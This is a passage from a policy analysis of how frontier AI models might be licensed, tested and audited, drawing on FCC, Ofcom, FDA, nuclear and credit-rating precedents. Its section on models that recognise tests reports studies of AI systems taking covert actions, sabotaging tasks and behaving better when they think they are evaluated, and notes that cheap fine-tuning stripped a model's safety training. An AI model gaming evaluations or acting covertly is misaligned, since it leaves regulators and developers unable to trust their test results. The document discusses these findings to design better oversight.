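The United States is in a stronger position because most leading developers are American and have their offices, staff and much of their computing power there. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would include a Chinese company that sells access to its model in the US. But the US government would have the same trouble collecting a fine from a developer with no American assets or customers that Ofcom has had with 4chan. A British regulator would have that trouble with nearly every developer it most wanted to supervise, so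 it would need either the US government's cooperation or a market that developers were unwilling to lose.

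## Permission before a model is trained, used or released

As well as covering the right developers, a statute must establish whether they need the regulator's permission before they train, use or release a model, a requirement known as prior approval. American broadcasters have needed prior approval since 1927. British phone and internet companies mostly do not, because Ofcom lets them start trading without it and intervenes if they break its rules. The AI bills borrow from both approaches, and some are less strict than they appear.

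### Licences in broadcasting and telecoms

A company that wants a new commercial radio station in the United States waits for the FCC to open a filing window. If rivals want the same frequency, the FCC auctions it. The winner applies for a construction permit, stating who owns the company and where the transmitter will stand. The FCC publishes the application, and competitors or listeners can petition against it. The FCC may grant the permit only if it finds that doing so would serve the public interest, and it must hold a hearing if a serious factual dispute remains. The company then has three years to build the station before it applies for the licence.

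A broadcast licence lasts up to eight years and carries conditions, such as limits on transmitter power and a duty to keep a file that the public can inspect. The owner cannot sell the station without the FCC's consent. The FCC must renew the licence if the station has served the public interest and avoided serious violations, and since 1996 it may not compare the holder with a rival who might do better. To revoke a licence early, the FCC must offer a hearing and carry the burden of proof. Revocations are rare, so the FCC gets most of its influence from the licence conditions and from when an owner needs its consent.

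AI models do not interfere with one another as radio signals do, so a regulator has no frequencies to share out. The US Supreme Court relied on the shortage of frequencies in 1943, and again in *Red Lion* (1969), when it let the FCC control broadcasters in ways that the First Amendment would forbid for newspapers. An AI licence would need another justification, and the obvious one is the danger that models pose.

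British television offers an example of a licence without scarcity. A channel that reaches viewers only by satellite or cable still needs a licence from Ofcom, but there is no quota. Ofcom can refuse only on a few grounds, chiefly that the applicant is not a "fit and proper" person or would probably break the content rules. The licence makes somebody answerable for the channel and gives Ofcom something to take away. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ofcom decided that the company behind the Russian state channel RT was not fit and proper, and revoked its licence with immediate effect. (EU sanctions had already taken RT off British screens.)

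A frontier developer's licence could work the same way. It would apply to the company rather than to each model, and would last as long as the company met conditions such as keeping its systems secure and monitoring internal use.

Telecoms firms in Britain need even less permission. The Communications Act 2003 replaced their individual licences with a general authorisation, under which anyone may run a network or sell a phone service without applying to Ofcom. They must follow Ofcom's General Conditions on matters such as emergency calls and switching provider, and they still need a licence for most of the spectrum they use. Ofcom can suspend a provider for serious and repeated breaches, and can act at once if a breach creates an immediate and serious threat to public safety or national security.

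The FCC has a similar arrangement for domestic phone carriers, which have had blanket permission to operate since 1999, but it can revoke a single company's permission. In October 2021 it revoked the permission of China Telecom's American subsidiary on national security grounds and gave the company 60 days to stop serving customers.

The FRONTIER Act is closer to a general authorisation than to a licence. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement every year and paying a fee. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, not safety, and the bill gives the under secretary no grounds for rejecting a complete one. A developer that ignored the rule would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a company that has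 spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. Officials could still use the register to find out whom to call in an emergency and who owns 5% or more of a private laboratory.

General authorisation suits telecoms because a bad provider usually does limited damage before the regulator catches it. China Telecom could have 60 days to wind down because nobody expected a disaster in that time. If a frontier developer's first serious breach might be catastrophic, the regulator needs some control before a model is trained, used or released.

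### Proof of safety first: medicines and nuclear power

Drug regulators keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and that it works. Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, a year after more than 100 Americans died from taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent. Manufacturers had to send the evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug, but could normally go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA examiner, kept thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961 largely by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, requiring the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold and manufacturers to prove that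 it worked.

The FDA now also reviews a new drug before it is given to human volunteers. The company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and waits 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trial on hold. Trials then expand from a few dozen people to hundreds or thousands before the company applies to sell the drug. A drug company cannot avoid the FDA by testing a product only on its own staff, but several AI proposals would let a developer use a new model internally without any review.

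In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on the results of required experiments, and they doubt that it would transfer easily to AI. Unlike a drug, which is a fixed substance with a stated use, a model changes when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. Its harms can also spread to people who never used it, whereas a drug's fall mostly on the patient. Several companies may share responsibility for an AI product, from the one that trained the model to the one that sells the app.

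Their most difficult objection is that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on some AI harms, whereas a drug trial can estimate how often a side effect occurs. If a month of testing finds nothing, the testers may only have missed something. One partial answer is to test whether a model can cause the harm at all. If it cannot help a trained biologist make a pathogen, the regulator does not need to estimate how many users would try. That argument gets weaker as models improve, and approval then has to rest on the developer's safeguards, which are harder to judge. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule approval out, but they want regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests first.

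Opponents of AI licensing more often cite nuclear power. Under the original American system, a utility needed a construction permit and then, once it had built the plant, an operating licence. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was essentially complete by 1984 and cost about $6 billion. A dispute over evacuation plans held up its full operating licence until 1989. By then the owner had agreed with the state to close the plant, and it never operated commercially.

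The wider record looks just as bad. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered none for about 30 years. They burned a lot of coal instead, and its pollution killed far more people than American reactors have. A nuclear regulator had little reason to take those deaths into account, because officials are blamed for approving a plant that melts down but rarely for the effects of a plant not being built.

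Licensing was only one cause. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates made long building projects more expensive. A 2020 study in *Joule*, led by Philip Eash-Gates, found that safety rules explained some of the rise in American nuclear construction costs, but so did falling productivity on site and indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. At Vogtle in Georgia, home of the newest American reactors, licensing took about four years and construction then took more than eleven. South Korea brought its costs down while licensing every plant. The American drug industry is the largest in the world and faces one of the strictest approval systems.

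The nuclear objection is therefore a good argument against a badly designed licence but a weaker one against licensing in general. A four-year review would make no sense for a model that its developer will replace within months. A regulator should also make its main demands before a company has spent the money, and should have a duty to consider the losses caused by delay. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The FRONTIER Act's safety test already weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, so an AI regulator using that test would have such a duty from the start.

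### Four gates for an AI model

A regulator could require a developer to get permission before training a model, before its own staff use it, before selected customers get access, or before general release. At each later stage, the regulator would know more about the model but could prevent fewer of the possible harms.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop companies building superintelligence, would put its main licensing check before training starts. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for managing risk, including how they would shut the system down. The regulator would have to judge the plans and the company, because there would be no model to test yet. But only a refusal at this stage would prevent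 the creation of weights that could be stolen.

The plan adds a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips reach that speed at peak performance. At a realistic 40% of peak, they would need almost eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would cover many facilities that could not train a regulated model in any useful time. Companies building products on licensed models would also need an application licence, although the regulator would automatically approve products close to ones it had already licensed.

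ControlAI would also forbid some capabilities outright, including improving other AI systems and surpassing human intelligence in general tasks. The first ban would stop work already under way, because developers use internal models for AI research. Under the international version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the regulator could revoke the licences of a company that broke the bans and delete its systems. The proposal combines a licensing scheme with a halt to the most advanced research, and a legislature could adopt the licensing scheme without the halt.

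Internal deployment is a better stage at which to test a model, because the model exists but outsiders cannot use it yet. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, but leaves the decision to the company. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor. Models would have to pass the SRO's safety evaluations before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use them. The SAFE AI Act's embedded government evaluators would serve the same purpose.

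Internal deployment has no single launch day. Engineers try out unfinished versions throughout training, and a regulator that had to approve each one would soon fall behind. The statute could instead require permission before a model is first allowed to act on its own with access to company code or large computing clusters, and again after a marked increase in ability. Between those points, a company licence with conditions would work better than a separate certificate for each version. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend continuous monitoring and certifying a developer's processes, rather than certifying a particular model on a particular date.

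Limited release resembles the early stages of a drug trial. A few known customers use the model while the developer watches what happens and can still cut off access. The FRONTIER Act regulates this stage lightly. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment. If a developer deploys a model under confidentiality for security reasons, it can delay its public report as long as it sends the report to the under secretary by the time of deployment. This lets officials see the report before the public does, but does not give them the power to make the developer complete the limited release before releasing the model more widely.

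Most political attention has gone to general release. An earlier Senate bill, described in the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to ensure that the most advanced models were evaluated before deployment. It compared these evaluations to reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign takeovers one at a time and can clear them with conditions. Google's proposed review would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.

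In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a stronger version with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The commerce secretary might be able to request proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week, but by 14 September they had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

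The proposals also differ in what happens if the government does nothing.

| Proposal | Main gate | If the government has not acted |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's plan | Start of training | Developer waits |
| Thomas's SRO | Internal or external deployment | Developer waits until the model passes |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Developer waits |
| Google's plan | Up to 30 days before release | Developer can go ahead in the voluntary phase; unsettled after that |
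| OpenAI's blueprint | Before public release | Developer goes ahead once the deadline passes |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Release | Developer probably goes ahead; no text by mid-September |
| July FRONTIER Act | None, apart from emergency orders | Developer goes ahead |

OpenAI's blueprint has the same weakness as the 1938 drug law, because it treats a lack of response from CAISI as consent. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that this check would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. Requiring every developer to wait for explicit approval would create the opposite problem, because an understaffed office could delay the whole industry.

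The FDA's rule for human trials is a reasonable compromise. A company can proceed after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold, and one permitted reason for a hold is that the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. A similar rule for AI would require the developer to produce the evidence, but the regulator could not stall a model just by failing to reply.

### The June order and the August framework

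While Congress debated, the executive branch improvised a control on general release. In the spring, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, the White House considered vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models before release, but without the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

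Under the executive order of 2 June, companies may choose to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, as the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make access to models compulsory but would still not require approval. The director of the National Security Agency could only offer guidance on the test results.

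The export controls on Anthropic's newest models followed ten days after the order. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and said that the government had asked for the limited launch. News emerged on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad release. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes this sequence and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

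Legally, this is not a licensing system, because the order does not forbid a developer to release a model without clearance. OpenAI could have declined the government's request. The evidence also comes from only two companies over about a month, and Thomas notes that the government has since lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. But OpenAI still waited 12 days for a permission the order did not require, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". The company had just seen a competitor lose two products. For a developer in that position, a government request is close to a command, so the think tank is right about the practical effect.

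The arrangement lacks the safeguards of a real licence. A broadcaster facing revocation gets a hearing, and the FCC has to prove its case. An AI developer cannot point to a public standard that its model has met, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a rival release its own, or give one political party early access before an election. It has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the framework is secret.

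Broadcasters call this kind of pressure "regulation by raised eyebrow". In 1975 the FCC's chairman pressed the television networks to keep sex and violence out of the early evening, without adopting a rule. The networks, which owned stations whose licences would come up for renewal, agreed. A federal judge ruled in 1976 that the pressure had violated the First Amendment, but an appeals court later set that decision aside on procedural grounds.

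The FRONTIER Act would partly close this informal route. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. A president who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, could argue that the clause did not apply. Trump has shown little enthusiasm for such limits. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that on the day in September when Thune told reporters "Congress has a job to do", Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

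### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot watch for misuse or ban a customer, and users can remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers led by Xiangyu Qi undid much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. They did this through OpenAI's service, where the company could later add checks that it could not have added to a copy on a user's computer.

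Approval for general release therefore should not cover publishing the model's weights. Before they are published, a regulator would need to test the model as an attacker would use it, with its safeguards removed and with extra training on the dangerous task. Similarly, a company that wants to sell a prescription drug over the counter must apply again, with evidence that people can use it safely without a doctor.

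The FRONTIER Act counts releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which obliges the developer to publish a new report. But the developer can publish that report at the same moment as the weights. If the under secretary first learned of the release from the report, an emergency order would not bind anyone who had already downloaded the weights.

Requiring permission for every open model would hinder too much useful work. Universities use open weights to study how models work, and a hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecoms agency recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them, because it found too little evidence of danger. Models have become far more capable since, which is a reason to require permission for models above a set level of dangerous ability, but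 not for every small model.

A permission requirement in the United States would also face a constitutional challenge. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and model weights might receive similar protection. If they did, the statute would need at least a short deadline for the regulator's decision and quick access to a judge, as the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965.

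Thomas suggests a registry for foreign open-weight models, whose developers have little reason to cooperate with an American regulator. The government would test models at public expense and list those that passed. If a model failed, whoever submitted it could propose a fix and pay for another test. Businesses could deploy only listed models, and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not fine-tuned them to weaken safeguards or increase dangerous capabilities.

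The registry would probably deter companies from running unlisted models, since a bank or cloud provider has lawyers and assets and would not risk a penalty. Thomas argues that enterprise use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. But someone who wants help with a weapon can download an unlisted model and run it on rented or private machines, and Thomas concedes that blocking will not stop a determined user. The registry would therefore mainly restrain the people least likely to attempt the worst kinds of misuse.

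An honest company could also sign the attestation and be wrong. Qi's team found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the data is harmless. A short safety test after each significant modification would be more reliable. The regulator would have to keep that test cheap, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them modified copies of a few popular ones.

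Congress could require American developers to get clearance before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, but it cannot require this of DeepSeek or Moonshot AI in China. Thomas's long-term answer, taken from Google's white paper, is for each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. The United States and China would then have to trust each other's regulators to decide which weights were safe to publish.

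## Testing and certification by licensed outside bodies

Whoever decides whether a model can go ahead needs reliable test results. The FCC needs the same for phones, routers and other devices that emit radio waves, and it leaves most of the testing to private companies. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar job to licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs).

### How the FCC approves a device

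A company that wants to sell a new phone in the United States first sends it to a laboratory that the FCC recognises. The laboratory must be accredited under an international standard for competence and impartiality, and an accreditation body reassesses it at least every two years. Engineers measure the phone's emissions and compare them with published limits. For example, a user's body may absorb no more than 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over any gram of tissue.

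The test report then goes to a certification body, which checks it against the FCC's rules and approves or rejects the phone. There are 39 of these bodies, 23 of them in the United States, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026). They must also retest a sample of roughly one in twenty of the products they have approved. For devices less likely to cause interference, the manufacturer can declare compliance itself and use any laboratory that keeps proper records, according to the FCC's *Approval Guide*.

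The FCC set up this system in 1998, partly so that its staff could spend less time on applications and more on enforcement. If a technology is so new that engineers have not settled how to test it, the certification body must still consult FCC staff, who examine the test results before anyone approves the device. FCC staff processed 1,202 of these cases in 2025, and a review can take several months.

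### Copied results and Chinese laboratories

Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent to run tests, but it doesn't prove that the laboratory ran the ones it reports. In March 2026 FCC staff asked SLG-CPC, a laboratory in the Chinese city of Dongguan, why its reports on different products contained identical data. The laboratory did not dispute the finding, identified 21 more products with the same problem, and blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures". In June the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) tentatively put the number of incorrect or falsified reports at 33.

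A second case followed in July. Shenzhen STS Test Services had submitted duplicate results for 40 products, according to the FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces National Security Enforcement Actions* (2026). In one instance the same results covered a small PC and a pair of wireless earbuds.

FCC staff could compare the reports because certification bodies must send the agency the test data behind every approval. An AI regulator would need the same access to raw results, since a well-written summary can hide the fact that nobody ran a test. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary could see the material supporting an IVO's report, but only on request.

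The FCC also restricts who may own the laboratories it recognises. Since 2025 it has refused to recognise any laboratory in which a foreign adversary's government, or a company on one of several federal security lists, holds a stake of 10% or more. By July 2026 it had removed or rejected 23 laboratories under that rule. On 29 October it voted that from December 2028 it would stop recognising all laboratories in China, and in other countries that do not treat American laboratories equally. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, reported that the vote was unanimous.

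The delay reflects how dependent the American market has become on Chinese laboratories. They tested 82% of its electronics in 2025, while American laboratories tested about 4%, according to figures from FCC chairman Brendan Carr in The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the ban would raise costs and delay products, and that Washington had dismissed its offers to negotiate mutual recognition, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026).

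Carr worries mainly that laboratories, which see confidential products months before they go on sale, could steal the designs or let insecure equipment through. An IVO would see unreleased models and the security around their weights, which makes it a far more attractive target for spies. Yet the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules require independence only from the AI industry. The under secretary could limit foreign ownership by regulation, which would be much easier before the first licence is issued than after developers have come to rely on a particular firm.

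### Independent verification under the FRONTIER Act

Only very large developers, such as the invented chatbot company Aldgate, would need an IVO. Aldgate would also need the yearly audit that the bill requires of every large developer. The auditor checks whether Aldgate followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

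The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the under secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant would have to describe the tests it planned to use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend and check fixes, and which experts would do the work. It would also have to disclose its funding and audit its own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. The under secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent and that every element of its plan was adequate.

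Aldgate would then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the under secretary first licensed one with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for that first licence, so if no applicant were good enough, the duty to hire one would never begin. Even if the first licence came three months after the rules, Aldgate could take the full year to hire an IVO, and the IVO could take another six months to produce its first report, which would then arrive 27 months after the bill became law.

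Once hired, the IVO could demand unredacted records and access to Aldgate's systems and staff. Aldgate could impose only narrow security rules, such as making assessors work on its premises, and the IVO would have to report any serious limit on what it could see. The assessment would cover both the models Aldgate sells and those only its employees use. The government and Aldgate would receive the assessment at the same time, so Aldgate could not ask for a softer draft before officials saw it.

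| Step | Deadline | If the assessment arrives on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| IVO sends its assessment to the government and Aldgate | At least every six months | 1 March |
| Aldgate tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommended fixes | 14 days after receiving the assessment | 15 March |
| IVO gives a signed opinion on whether Aldgate's response is adequate | 7 days after receiving that reply | 22 March |
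| Aldgate reports to the government, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment | 30 days after receiving the assessment | 31 March |

The bill adds a faster procedure because six months is a long time for a company that releases several models a year. If new information led the IVO to decide that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. Aldgate would have seven days to reply, and the IVO would have another seven to judge the reply. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could consider an emergency order.

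Suppose, though, that the IVO decides on 22 March that Aldgate's fixes are inadequate but sees no imminent danger. Aldgate could keep selling its model, whereas a phone that fails its test cannot go on sale. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or skipping a report, but does not expressly set any for rejecting the IVO's advice. The under secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close the gap if a court read the phrase as applying to developers as well as IVOs. Publication would put some pressure on Aldgate, because its customers and insurers could read the summary. But if a regulator wants IVO findings to work like FCC certificates, it needs a statute that sets a consequence for a bad finding.

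An IVO could lose its licence if its plan proved misleading, if it departed materially from the plan, or if it lost its independence. The under secretary would also have to revoke the licence if technology made the IVO's methods obsolete, or if the safeguards it had verified turned out to be inadequate. In the last case, the IVO could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This defence gives assessors a good reason to put warnings in writing, though it may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness.

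Licensed IVOs would have much less to fear from the courts. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only if its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that shields the makers of pandemic vaccines. If an IVO knowingly approved worthless safeguards and a cyberattack then destroyed $5 billion of property without hurting anyone, the owners could recover nothing from the IVO.

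The argument for immunity is that a single catastrophe would bankrupt any assessor, so no sensible firm would enter the business without protection. That would justify a cap on damages, but it is a weak reason to protect an assessor that lied. The bill's section on IVOs sets no fine for knowingly false reports. The main penalty would be losing the licence, although the general federal law against lying to the government might also apply.

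### Measuring a model

Two competent laboratories that test the same phone should get almost the same number, and both will compare it with the same limit. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent number. Its test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and each IVO may propose its own way of assessing that. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees this as a strength because Congress would not have to legislate detailed technical standards that would soon be out of date. But two licensed IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaking a rule.

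The tests are also weaker than radio measurements. In November 2025 a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare results. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' complaint that scores often come without a statement of uncertainty.

Uncertainty matters most when a test finds no failures. Suppose assessors try 300 times to get help with a weapon and the model refuses every time. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The assessors can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. At 1%, 100,000 similar attempts by real users would succeed about 1,000 times. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the assessors would need about three million attempts without a failure.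 Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of request they had tried.

Tests also become less useful once models score near the maximum on them. Developers used to show that a model was safe by reporting that it failed tests of dangerous knowledge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A high score on a written test doesn't establish that a model could guide a novice through real laboratory work, but the developer can no longer use that test to show that the model is safe.

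#### Models that recognise a test

Unlike phones, some products lower their emissions when they are tested in a laboratory. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving.

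AI models can behave differently in tests without anyone having programmed them to. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from evaluations and from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless, so it matters more whether its behaviour changes.

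Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied that question with OpenAI later the same year. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or sabotaging a task, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being evaluated. The researchers varied how much of this reasoning the model did and found that it misbehaved more when it did less. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model thought it was being tested.

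By February 2026 the problem was serious enough that Apollo declined to give a formal verdict on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial new experiments. An IVO in the same position would still have to report to the government within six months. It could describe the limits of its work, but the bill does not specify whether an inconclusive assessment counts as a failure. It should count as one, because otherwise a developer would benefit from having a model that nobody could test.

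As the Volkswagen case suggests, an independent verification organisation (IVO) could study records of how a model behaves in ordinary work, both inside and outside the company, and could run some tests through a normal customer account without warning the developer. Researchers can also look for signs inside a model that it has recognised a test, and suppress them to see whether its behaviour changes. None of these methods is nearly as reliable as a radio measurement.

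By the FCC's standard, government staff would review most tests for catastrophic risk themselves, because the methods are immature. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the reverse, since the under secretary would approve an IVO's methods in advance and then leave the hardest judgements to the IVO. The shortage of government experts makes delegation attractive, but it also makes it harder for officials to tell a good plan from a bad one. It would be better for government testers to handle the most dangerous and least settled questions, such as whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and for IVOs to check security, monitoring and whether the company does what it promised.

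### When the developer chooses the assessor

Phone makers choose and pay the laboratories that test their phones for FCC certification, which creates a conflict of interest. This conflict is manageable because a second laboratory can repeat a measurement and show whether it was false. Such conflicts do more damage when a lenient assessment is hard to prove wrong, as with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

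Investors originally bought ratings from credit rating agencies to help them judge whether a borrower would repay. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. A bank that had packaged thousands of home loans into a security could ask several agencies for a preliminary view, then hire the one that offered the best rating. Financial regulations made high ratings more valuable, because many institutions were allowed to buy only highly rated securities or could hold less capital if their securities were highly rated.

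Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. An analyst at Standard & Poor's had written to a colleague that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The ratings were too generous partly because the agencies' models relied on years of rising house prices and had little data on the newer kinds of loan. The agencies also had an incentive to rate generously because of their fees, and the weak data made it easier to do so.

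An IVO would have even more reason than a rating agency to please its client. A rating agency had hundreds of customers, but very few AI companies would be in the top tier, and losing one could put an IVO out of business. The bill bans financial ties between a large developer and its yearly auditor, as well as payment that depends on the result. It does not repeat those bans for IVOs, and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulation.

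Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomes the bill as the start of a competitive market of verifiers. Competition might produce better tests, but it could also reward lenient verifiers. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in a 2011 paper that as competition from the rating agency Fitch increased, its two larger rivals issued higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default.

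The most direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing who tests them. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law only required a study, and regulators never adopted the idea. Better evidence comes from an experiment covering nearly 500 factories in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo and colleagues compared the usual system, in which factories hired their own pollution auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a fixed fee, other inspectors repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

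Assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of each is unclear, and a chimney's emissions are easier to check than an IVO's opinion. Still, the central fund would be simple to copy: the largest developers could pay a fee to the under secretary, who would appoint each one's IVO for a fixed term. With so few IVOs, the choice would hardly be random, but developers could no longer dismiss an assessor for reporting bad news.

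The bill already contains a version of the repeated measurements, since the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an IVO's findings. Congress could strengthen that power by requiring its regular use, for example by having a different IVO or the government's own testers repeat a random part of each developer's assessment every year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on whether IVOs were independent.

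Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's processes instead of a single model, which would address a different weakness, that results go out of date. An IVO would already do much of this, because it would assess the company's governance and monitoring as well as its framework. But a company can keep excellent records while building a dangerous model, so an assessor needs to check whether the process catches real problems. The assessor could plant a known fault, such as a test version of a model that tries to evade monitoring, and see whether staff find it.

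California has begun with a register of AI auditors under AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). As the bill stood in March, auditors would have had to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, follow industry standards and avoid conflicts of interest, and the agency would have managed reports of misconduct, according to a summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. The 2025 version defined a "covered audit" as one that state law required an independent auditor to carry out, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, did not require independent audits when the governor signed it, so a register limited to covered audits would not by itself lead to an audit of a frontier developer.

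A register is also easier to join than the FRONTIER Act's licensing system, because the state can list an auditor without first deciding that its methods work. The federal government does not yet have even a register, and no federal licence will exist when frontier developers have to choose the auditors that the White House task force has demanded.

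## Information powers, security supervision and incident reports

An assessor who reports every six months can miss much of what happens between reports. Most of the evidence about a frontier model's behaviour is in the developer's logs, test results and internal messages, and a regulator that cannot obtain them depends on what the company chooses to share. Communications regulators can demand such records from the firms they regulate, and also require those firms to report certain failures without being asked.

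### Ofcom's power to demand information

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can send a company an information notice, which is a legal demand for information the regulator reasonably needs to do its job. The notice must explain why Ofcom wants the information and set a deadline. Ofcom can also make the company generate information it does not already hold.

The accuracy of a written reply depends on how well the company knows its own systems. Fenix, which runs the subscription site OnlyFans, told Ofcom that its age-checking software challenged anyone who looked younger than 23, but the threshold was actually set at 20. Ofcom had requested the information under an older law on video platforms, and in March 2025 it fined Fenix £1.05 million for the inaccurate answers.

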